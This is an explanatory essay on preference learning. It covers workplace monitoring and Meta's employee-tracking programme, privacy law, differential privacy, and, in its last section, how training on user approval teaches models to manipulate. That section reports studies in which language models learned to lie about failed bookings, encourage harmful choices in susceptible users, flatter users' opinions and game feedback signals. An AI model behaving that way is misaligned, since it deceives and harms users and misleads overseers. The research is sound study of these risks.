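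Workplace experiments show that the change can go in either direction. Ethan Bernstein, in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), placed student researchers on the production lines of a mobile phone factory in southern China. They found that workers hid faster ways of doing the job when managers were looking, partly to avoid having to explain them. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10–15%. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that had installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Detectable theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen money could account for. Staff had apparently put more effort into selling.

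A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance, which is unsurprising given results like these. Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly less satisfied (−0.10). These correlations are small, and many of the studies were surveys, in which stressful workplaces may have been more likely to monitor. Monitoring should worry someone trying to learn preferences more than it worries a manager, who could reasonably conclude that it makes little difference on average. An average of zero can conceal large changes in what people do when watched, and those changes corrupt the record from which their preferences are learned.

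### Why recording more does not help

Suppose a driver prefers the back streets by one point, equivalent to one minute of travel, but the back streets pass a betting shop where the driver sometimes stops. Having that stop on record bothers the driver as much as 1.5 minutes of extra travel. The assistant then sees the effect of both:

observed gap = true gap − cost of being seen = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

With β = 1, the driver would take the back streets on 73% of trips if nobody were recording, but takes them on 38% when the assistant is recording. After 1,000 recorded trips, the 95% interval for the utility gap runs from −0.63 to −0.37, which is narrow but far from the true value of 1. Further trips will narrow the interval around the same wrong value, because they determine only the difference between the preference and the discomfort, just as copy rates determine only the product of liking and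 acting.

The assistant is right in one respect, because a driver who dislikes being seen on the back streets is better off on the main road while the recording lasts. But the recording makes every trip one point worse for that driver, and the resulting data make it look as though the driver wanted the main road all along. The discomfort of being watched causes both the moral harm and the error in the estimate, so a designer who reduces it also gets better data.

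Monitoring distorts behaviour most for the preferences that are hardest to learn any other way. Many people might change their route to hide an affair or a visit to a clinic or union office, but few do so to hide a preference for quiet roads. Designers who monitor people closely because the revealing behaviour is private should expect people to hide it more in response.

Secret monitoring would avoid this reaction, but it would abandon consent altogether. It also works only until people find out, and Penney's figures suggest that they may then change their behaviour. A more acceptable solution is to look for a measure that exists whether or not anyone is monitoring the individual. Jin and Vasserman could detect the change in driving because insurers receive accident claims from everyone, and Penney used totals that did not identify any reader. For the route planner, a council's traffic counter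 on the back streets could show whether fewer cars use them once a city's drivers install the app, but not which drivers had changed their route, or why.

The consequences that people expect from being watched also affect how they behave. The insured drivers had a discount at stake, which gave them a reason to brake gently. A log that can never affect its subject's pay, premium or reputation should distort behaviour less, but only if the subject believes that it can't.

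### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

A monitoring program at Meta tested whether employees believed such assurances. In April 2026, the company began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US employees' computers. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, took occasional screenshots, and supplied the results as training data for Meta's AI models. According to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026), Meta explained in an internal announcement that AI models still lacked basic computer skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

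This aim is close to preference learning, but Meta wanted to copy how its employees used a computer (their policy) so that an AI agent could do office tasks, not to learn what the employees wanted. The data was still the same implicit feedback that a preference learner would use, and the objections to collecting it apply whatever the company calls the result. One employee analysed the software's log files and concluded that the data could support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Meta called these conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate".

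Employees could not opt out at first. Neowin reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told them so when they complained. The monitored programs included Gmail, Google Chat and Metamate, the company's internal assistant. By June the list covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to a Reuters article republished by Allwork.Space as *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Employees feared that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the software.

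The software also affected people outside the programme. Meta told employees abroad that it would capture any email or chat message they sent to an American colleague who was running it. The company said it would separate the data from details identifying the employee, a measure meant to protect privacy. It said it therefore could not look up or delete any individual's records, which removed one of the main ways people can protect their own privacy.

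Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting, arguing that AI models improve by observing skilled people at work (Quartz, 2026). According to DIGIT, he said that nobody was using the data for "surveillance or performance tracking". Meta relaxed the programme on 2 June, when a memo by Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI division, allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and to request an exemption (Allwork.Space, *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash*, 2026).

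The pauses gave employees some control over the worst moments, such as filling in a tax form, but they had to remember to use them. To get the exemption, employees had to identify themselves to their employer as objectors. A pause button also produces selection bias, because the record will underrepresent whatever people consider sensitive. This hardly matters for teaching an agent to use dropdown menus, but it would matter a great deal if someone later used the logs to work out what employees care about.

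The safeguards then failed. According to Outlook Business, Kasriel confirmed that Meta had discovered a security flaw on 18 June and that the first fix did not secure the data. On 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could read databases of information collected by MCI. The databases contained private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, and one employee reported seeing tax and medical records. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5. The company paused the programme the same day. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying there was no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

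Three weeks later, 26 employees sued Meta in California over a round of lay-offs. Mion (2026), in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*, reports their claim that the company used AI and keystroke monitoring in a way that singled out people on medical or parental leave. The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) gives the same account. These allegations do not establish that Meta used MCI data to decide whom to dismiss, but they illustrate the objection from power. A person on leave produces few keystrokes, and employees who cannot inspect how their employer uses a log cannot tell whether the employer has kept its word.

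In mid-September 2026, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company had not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it had trained any model on them.

### The law in late 2026

Employees in the United States have few legal protections against monitoring by their employer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter, and it covers route planners as well as employers. Anyone who processes personal data about people in the EU must have one of six legal grounds. If a company relies on consent, people must give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Regulators are sceptical of consent from employees, because few people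 feel free to refuse their boss. The usual alternative is *legitimate interests*, which requires the company to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

A legal ground is only the start. The main duties that follow are these:

- **Purpose limitation.** The company must state its purpose in advance and may not reuse the data for an incompatible one.
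- **Data minimisation.** It may collect only what that purpose requires.
- **Storage limitation.** It may keep data that identify people only for as long as the purpose requires.
- **Individual rights.** People can ask to see their data, object to some uses and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted.
- **Impact assessment.** Before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must assess the danger in writing.

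The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Purpose limitation, which resembles a legal version of Nissenbaum's transmission principle, is the hardest of these duties for a programme like MCI to meet. Kleanthi Sardeli, of the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that employees' chats exist for work communication, and that feeding them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither EU employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". That may be a defence, depending partly on whether the law treats the capture of European messages as incidental or as monitoring. The GDPR relaxes some rights, including deletion, when a company cannot tell whose data it holds, but the text of an email often names its author.

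The GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects, and these rules can also cover data from which such facts can be inferred. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules applied to publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a location history that shows regular visits to a cancer clinic may count as health data. A company can normally use such data for route planning only with the driver's explicit consent. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its definition of personal data, so a designer should check the current text.

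Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines count how a person types as biometric data. An employer may therefore be able to log which menu someone opened, subject to the GDPR, but may not use AI to infer from typing rhythm whether they are frustrated. The ban would apply to route-planning software that made such inferences in a courier's van, but not to the same software used by a commuter for their own travel, because it would not be a workplace system. The ban does not cover cameras that detect tiredness, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

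The Act also bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban is narrow because it applies only when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A route planner that learned when a driver was hungry and tired, and then directed them past a sponsor's restaurant, would be exploiting a weakness, but an overpriced meal is probably not significant harm. The case for significant harm would be much stronger if it sent a recovering gambler past a betting shop. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

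### A procedure for the route planner

Keeping a record may be lawful but still unjustified. A designer who wants to store a driver's location history for a year should use five steps to test whether this is justified before collecting any data.

**The stated purpose of collecting data should be a specific decision that the data will improve.** A goal as broad as "understanding the driver" would justify recording everything. Here the decision is whether to suggest the main road or the back streets for a commute, and trips to clinics, friends and betting shops are not obviously relevant to it.

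**Estimating the gain.** In the earlier example, a driver with w = 0.5 is better off by one minute on the back streets, and a driver with w = 0.25 is better off by two on the main road. If the assistant considers the two equally likely, the main road is the safer suggestion, but the driver loses an average of half a minute per trip compared with perfect knowledge of w. Over 400 commutes a year, monitoring could therefore save at most 200 minutes on this decision, and the driver can recover some of that without monitoring by ignoring bad suggestions.

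**A less intrusive source may provide most of the benefit.** Suppose the assistant asks the driver one question about traffic, and 90% of drivers of each type answer it accurately. Following the answer cuts the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.15 minutes per trip, which saves 140 of the 200 minutes. The location history can then save at most another hour a year. A record of only whether the driver followed each suggested commute could save much of that hour. The calculation would be different for the driver who has panic attacks, because a wrong suggestion is far worse for them than a two-minute delay, but asking is still the quickest way to learn what that driver needs.

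**Refusing should carry no penalty.** The designer can test this by using the app on a spare phone for a week with recording declined. Apart from the personal suggestions, the maps should work as well as they do with recording on, at the same price and without a daily request to reconsider. The app would fail this test for a courier whose employer supplies the phone, however politely the consent screen is worded, because the employer will know who refused. Couriers need either a rule that keeps the log away from managers or an app that keeps no log.

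**Deletion date.** The two routes tie when w is 5/12, or about 0.42. Once the whole plausible range for w is above or below that figure, recording more trips is unlikely to change the suggestion, so the assistant can keep the estimate and delete the trips. The designer should also set a latest date for deletion, perhaps 90 days after recording starts, and tell the driver what it is. If the range still includes 0.42 on that date, the assistant should delete the trips anyway and ask the driver which road they prefer.

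## Learning preferences with less personal data

A deletion date limits how long a company holds a driver's trips. Other methods reduce what the company receives in the first place. Here they are in order, starting with the one that sends the least from the driver's phone:

| Method | What leaves the phone | Whom the driver must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Processing on the device | Nothing, if the phone also plans the route | The makers of the phone and the app |
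| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | Whoever receives the changes |
| Noise added before sharing | A deliberately unreliable answer | The app that adds the noise |
| Noise added by a collector | The true answer | The collector |

### Keeping the record on the phone

An assistant can sometimes ask drivers what they prefer instead of keeping a record. For example, it could show the main road and the back streets side by side, with the minutes and traffic on each, and let the driver tap one. If each choice takes two seconds, that adds up to 13 minutes over 400 commutes a year, far less than the 200 minutes that perfect knowledge of the driver's taste could save. This works only if drivers can tell at a glance which route they prefer.

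If drivers don't want to choose a route every time, the phone itself can learn their preferences. It records a driver's trips, estimates the driver's dislike of traffic from them and scores routes accordingly. However, requesting directions to a clinic from a server still reveals the visit. To prevent this, the phone has to download the map and traffic data for the whole city and plan the route itself.

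The drawback is that the phone has only one driver's trips to learn from, and ten trips may not show which road the driver prefers. Information from other drivers would help, but some of it would then have to leave their phones.

### Sharing model updates

In *federated learning*, a server sends the same model to many phones. Each phone trains the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round.

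An averaged model fits people with unusual tastes poorly. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) add a small private adapter that adjusts the shared model to one user and never leaves the device. The adapter needs only 12,288 weights for a block of 589,824 in the shared model. They divided 600 public comparisons between pairs of responses among five simulated users and trained a small language model for 80 rounds. By the end, the personalised models ranked about 75–85% of each user's pairs correctly, but they had trained on those same pairs, and ordinary federated learning did about as well. The experiment shows that a system can learn from several people's comparisons without pooling them, but not that the adapters improve predictions for new choices.

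The updates can also reveal the records from which the phone calculates them. The Google Maps model, for example, has a separate adjustment for most stretches of road. If a phone's update changed only the adjustments on the route to a clinic, the server could work out the trip. Encryption can limit the server to seeing the sum of many phones' updates, but if only one driver used a particular lane that day, the sum still shows that someone did. Hiding a single person's contribution requires adding random noise.

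### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system publishes or learns. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. In the standard definition, which Cho and Sun (2026) use in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every possible set of results satisfies

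P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ

The parameter ε, often called the *privacy budget*, sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the record has no effect on the results. At ε = 0.1, including the record can make a result at most 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most 2.7 times as likely. The parameter δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and is zero in the examples below.

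The words "differentially private" therefore mean little without the value of ε. At ε = 10, one record could make a result about 22,000 times as likely. *Aggregation* warns that some systems advertised as differentially private use settings too weak to provide much privacy. The definition of a record matters just as much. If each trip counts as a record with ε = 0.1, the limits add up, so the guarantee for a driver with 400 trips is only ε = 40.

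### Randomised response

The simplest differentially private method, *randomised response*, predates the definition of differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Suppose a company wants to know what share of drivers prefer quiet roads. Each driver's phone simulates a coin toss. On heads it sends the driver's true answer. On tails it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Each phone therefore sends the true answer with probability 0.75.

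A driver who prefers quiet roads sends "yes" with probability 0.75, and one who doesn't sends it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a driver prefers quiet roads, a "yes" raises this to 56% and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%. The driver can still deny that the answer reflects their preference, because the coin could have produced it.

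The company can still estimate the overall share, because it knows how often the coins change an answer. If 30% of drivers truly prefer quiet roads, then on average:

- share of "yes" reports = 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40
- estimated share = (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.30
- standard error with n drivers = √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ n) ÷ 0.5

The division by 0.5 doubles the random error in the reports. Without the coins, the standard error would be √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ n).

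| Drivers | Standard error without noise | Standard error with randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| 50 | 6.5 percentage points | 13.9 percentage points |

The noise roughly doubles the error in both rows, but this matters more when data are already sparse, as in the second row. With 1,000 drivers, the approximate 95% interval is 24% to 36%, so the company can still be confident that most drivers do not prefer quiet roads. With 50 drivers, the interval is 3% to 57%, so the company cannot tell whether those who prefer quiet roads are a small minority or a majority. Without noise, the interval for 50 drivers would be 17% to 43%.

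Getting the same precision with the noise would take about 230 drivers, so protecting each person better means questioning more people. That is easy for a company with millions of users. Apple has used differential privacy for years in an opt-in analytics programme, and now uses it to study how people use its AI features. MacStories' *Apple Is Using Differential Privacy to Improve Apple Intelligence* quotes the company's explanation that it polls devices on whether they have seen a particular fragment, and each device may send the true answer or a random one.

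### Noise added by a collector

A collector that receives the true answers can add noise just once, to the total. At the same ε, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.3 drivers, however many drivers take part. With 1,000 drivers, this is 0.13 percentage points, which adds almost nothing to the sampling error of 1.4 points. With 50 drivers, it is 2.6 points, which raises the overall standard error from 6.5 to 7.0 points.

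This is about half the error of randomised response, but the company now holds everyone's true answers. A flaw like the one that exposed Meta's employee data would reveal them, whatever the value of ε in the published figures.

Google has tried to reduce the trust this requires. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system in Google's Recorder app, which transcribes speech on Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt and upload some transcripts. The decryption keys go only to approved programs running on secure hardware that Google's staff cannot see into. A language model on that hardware sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings, and Google receives only totals with noise added, with ε = 1 for each user. Outsiders can check the published code, but the transcripts' protection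 before the noise is added still depends on the hardware, which Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge has known weaknesses.

### The cost to learning from comparisons

Training a system on people's choices is harder than counting those choices, because the system has to estimate many quantities at once. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, applied randomised response to 38,821 comparisons between chatbot responses, so some labels marked the wrong response as preferred. They show that if each label is correct with probability α, n noisy labels are worth about (2α − 1)²n true ones. At ε = ln 3, the noise removes three quarters of the information. The table applies this formula to their experiment with a small language model.

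| ε | Labels left correct | Equivalent number of true labels | Win rate on test comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |
| No privacy | 100% | 38,821 | 70.4% |

The model's win rate was 53.8% before any training on preferences, so the comparisons did not help at ε = 0.1. The result without privacy came from a different training method, so noise may not explain the whole gap of ten percentage points between the last two rows.

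Randomising the labels also protects only part of the record. If a driver compares two routes to a clinic, the destination is usually more sensitive than the choice of route, but it appears in the question, which isn't randomised. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole comparison, including the user's request and both responses. A trusted collector adds noise while training a reward model, which is then used to pick the best of several responses from an existing public model. This last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because processing a differentially private result can't weaken its guarantee unless the original data is used again. Methods that also train the chatbot on the comparisons must split either the data or the privacy budget between training the reward model and training the chatbot.

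With 32,000 comparisons for training, Cho and Sun's reward model correctly predicted 58.9% of test choices at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two other private methods scored 52–53%, but the comparison is uneven. Those methods produce no reward model, so Cho and Sun scored them by the probability each trained chatbot gave to the two responses. They also report no result without privacy, so it is unknown how much the noise reduces accuracy. The reduction may be small here, because quadrupling ε raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Cho and Sun suggest that accuracy is limited mainly by their deliberately simple reward model.

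Their theory explains why privacy protection does more harm when data are sparse, even with a trusted collector. Halving the number of comparisons doubles the ordinary statistical error but quadruples the error due to privacy. Ignoring constants, the privacy error is larger when there are fewer than 1/ε² comparisons, which is 100 at ε = 0.1. With too much noise, learning can make a system worse. In one simulation with 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, a rival method produced a system that fell almost five times as far short of the best result as the system it started from.

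### Studying AI use through private totals

AI companies also use these methods to find out what their users do. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on Google's study of 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images. No one looked at the images or prompts for the study. The team used the method from *Urania* (2025), which groups similar conversations and describes each group under differential privacy. All the published statistics together have ε of at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4% more likely. This guarantee is per conversation, so for someone with 50 conversations in the sample, ε would be 2.

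In conversations about social media trends, users started again with the same or nearly the same request about twice as often as they asked for a small change to the image. They might have disliked the first version or enjoyed seeing another. Nobody could read the conversations to find out, or to check whether the language model had classified them correctly. The team also could not tell whether two conversations came from the same person, so they could not track how anyone's tastes changed.

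Anthropic studies conversations with its AI model, Claude, using a system introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now called Anthropic Insights. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one. The system then groups the answers, drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and gives researchers only descriptions and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo.

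Questions about preferences can produce misleading answers in such a system. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a hypothetical study that asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude would give an answer for every conversation, and might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations disliked running because they preferred sitting still. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "not applicable". The outside teams first tested their questions on public conversations, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

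The system relies on practical privacy safeguards, which carry no mathematical guarantee. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries protected in this way can reveal a person's medical history, using a local copy of the system and invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack impractical against the real system.

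### What these methods leave unprotected

Differential privacy limits how much one driver's record can change the result, but a personal suggestion must depend heavily on that record to be useful. At ε = ln 3, no differentially private procedure could suggest the right road more than 75% of the time both to drivers who love quiet and to drivers who love speed. At the stricter setting of ε = 0.04, the limit is 51%. A system that serves one person must therefore keep that person's exact data, or something learned from it, somewhere. The designer can keep this information on the phone and add noise only to what other people receive, but a thief, a suspicious partner or an employer who owns the phone may still gain access to it.

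Findings about groups can expose their members too. Suppose a differentially private study finds that 90% of the drivers who visit a union office take the back streets to get there. The result would be almost the same without any one driver's data, so the differential privacy guarantee holds, but an employer now knows to watch those streets. Drivers who refused to take part are exposed as well. Anthropic considers it a privacy harm if a study reveals something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation, but not if it describes millions of people.

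Leaving small groups out of the results doesn't always hide them. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. Readers can work out that the one missing conversation had high frustration.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. If a phone answers the same question with fresh coin tosses every week, ε grows from 1.1 to 9.9 after nine weeks. Guessing the driver's true answer from the majority of the nine would be right 95% of the time, compared with 75% after one answer. The phone could resend its first noisy answer every week, but then the company would not notice if the driver's taste changed. If the phone instead spread the original ε of 1.1 over nine weeks, each answer would be true only 53% of the time, and a weekly estimate from 1,000 drivers would have a standard error of 26 percentage points. Apple's *Differential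 Privacy Technical Overview* describes another way to keep ε down, in which the device sends only one random row of the table that encodes its data.

A system can protect a person's data and still manipulate that person. An assistant could steer tired, hungry drivers past a sponsor's restaurant without sending any data to the company. Keeping the data on the phone would even make the manipulation harder to discover, because no regulator or researcher would see the suggestions.

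## Stopping a system from changing the preferences it measures

An assistant that steers hungry drivers past a sponsor's restaurant manipulates them because somebody wanted the sponsor's money. A system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, if its designers train it on a measure of satisfaction that can rise even when people are no better off.

### How the incentive arises

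Suppose a designer trains the route assistant to earn as many thumbs-up as possible at the end of trips. The assistant could earn them by finding better routes. It could also overstate the journey time, because a driver who expected 30 minutes and arrives in 25 will be pleased, even if another road would have taken 20. Or it could change what drivers want. Drivers who care only about speed are easy to satisfy, so constant warnings about delays might raise ratings by turning relaxed drivers into hurried ones. Training would reinforce any of these behaviours that earned a thumbs-up, because the rating doesn't show how the assistant earned it.

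*Manipulation* is influence that works by exploiting a person's weaknesses or ignorance rather than by giving them reasons. Overstating the journey time is manipulation because it works only on drivers who don't know the true time. The warnings are harder to classify, because an accurate warning gives the driver a reason to hurry, while an exaggerated one exploits anxiety.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would increase the reward it receives in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's actions through a person's beliefs or tastes to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs or tastes. It may never act on the incentive, because it may have too little data or training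 to discover how. A route planner also has fewer ways to change a person than a chatbot does.

### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that suggests one video a day and earns a reward when the user watches it to the end. Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each video. Five concern things people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. Ten matching numbers describe each user's preferences and susceptibility to the tricks. If Δ_R is the distance between video and user on the preference numbers, and Δ_p the distance on the weakness numbers, then

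P(user watches to the end) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

Zero represents whatever else the user would have done with the time, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. The tricks affect the first formula but not the second. Here are two invented videos:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of watching to the end | Value if watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
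| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
| Serial with cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A recommender that earns its reward from completed views will pick the serial.

Gorman and Armstrong gave their recommenders 1,000 new videos to choose from each day and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew both the users' preferences and their weaknesses got its videos watched about 77% of the time but left users worse off, with an average value of −2.4. One that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences got its videos watched only 46% of the time, but the average value was about +3.

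They also tried recommenders that started with less information and learned from what users watched. The one that started with only the user's preferences did the least harm, but its suggestions got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with only the weaknesses did the most harm at first and then improved. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values. This is a problem for anyone inferring preferences from behaviour, because separating a preference from a mistake requires some model of the mistakes. However, the choice of target did more harm than the choice of data, since every recommender that aimed for completed views left users worse off, whatever information it started with.

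Whether the recommender harms users, and by how much, depends on the value of their time. A 77% completion rate implies that Δ_R² and Δ_p² add up to about 0.26. The two are symmetric in the model, so Δ_R² is about 0.13 and each completed video is worth about −3. If users had duller alternatives, so that the formula began with 20 instead of 10, the same recommender would leave them about 5 points better off, compared with 7.6 for the one that follows preferences. If the formula began with a number above about 27, the recommender that maximises views would be better for users than the one that follows preferences, because they finish more of its videos.

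The model also assumes that tricks hold attention as strongly as real interest does, that they are worth nothing to the user, and that nobody notices them and leaves. The first assumption is sometimes realistic. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which people clicked more because they could not find what they were looking for. A driver who keeps reopening a confusing map would also look highly engaged. But the simulated users' preferences never change, so the model shows only how a system can exploit people without changing what they want.

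### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early test of whether language models would discover manipulation for themselves. They started with a small model that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. Each round of training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. There were four settings:

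- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence. The model learned to encourage them if they would approve.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
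- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every user was susceptible to them. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give the others sound advice.

Training would favour this because it gets slightly more approval. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 20% and 90%. Giving everyone sound advice then gets approval in 79.2% of conversations, and encouraging everyone gets it in 21.4%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice gets it in 80.2%, which would look to the company like a small improvement.

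The safeguards sometimes made matters worse. Mixing in standard safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the trained model replaced lies about bookings with subtler attempts to put users off travelling, which are harder to detect. The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users did not differ on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

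The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harmful answers. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since it assumes people who take up a harmful habit will enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. They reply that the result holds even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. They also tested only fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, in conversations of one or two turns.

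### What later studies of real users add

A test on users of Meta's AI assistant confirms that training can teach a model to game real people's feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The paper then trained three versions of the assistant, weighting predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried each version on at least a million prompts.

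The version that gave hearts the highest weight received 28% more of them, or about 280 more per million replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said it at every turn. Users tend to send hearts as a conversation ends, a habit that also distorted the signals from Meta's AI characters. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues report no targeting of vulnerable people, though hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

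Evidence from conversations with Claude supports the assumption that some real users approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis system to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common way of distorting beliefs was agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and users often asked for that agreement.

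In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on these ratings would therefore reward some of the most worrying conversations. But Sharma and colleagues did not test whether such training had caused the behaviour, or whether Claude treated susceptible users differently. Their results support the premise of the experiment by Williams and colleagues more than its conclusion.

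Other researchers now test manipulation on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health, some with real stakes for the participants. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far people change their beliefs and behaviour. A model might use such techniques constantly without persuading anyone.

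### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and launched the update.

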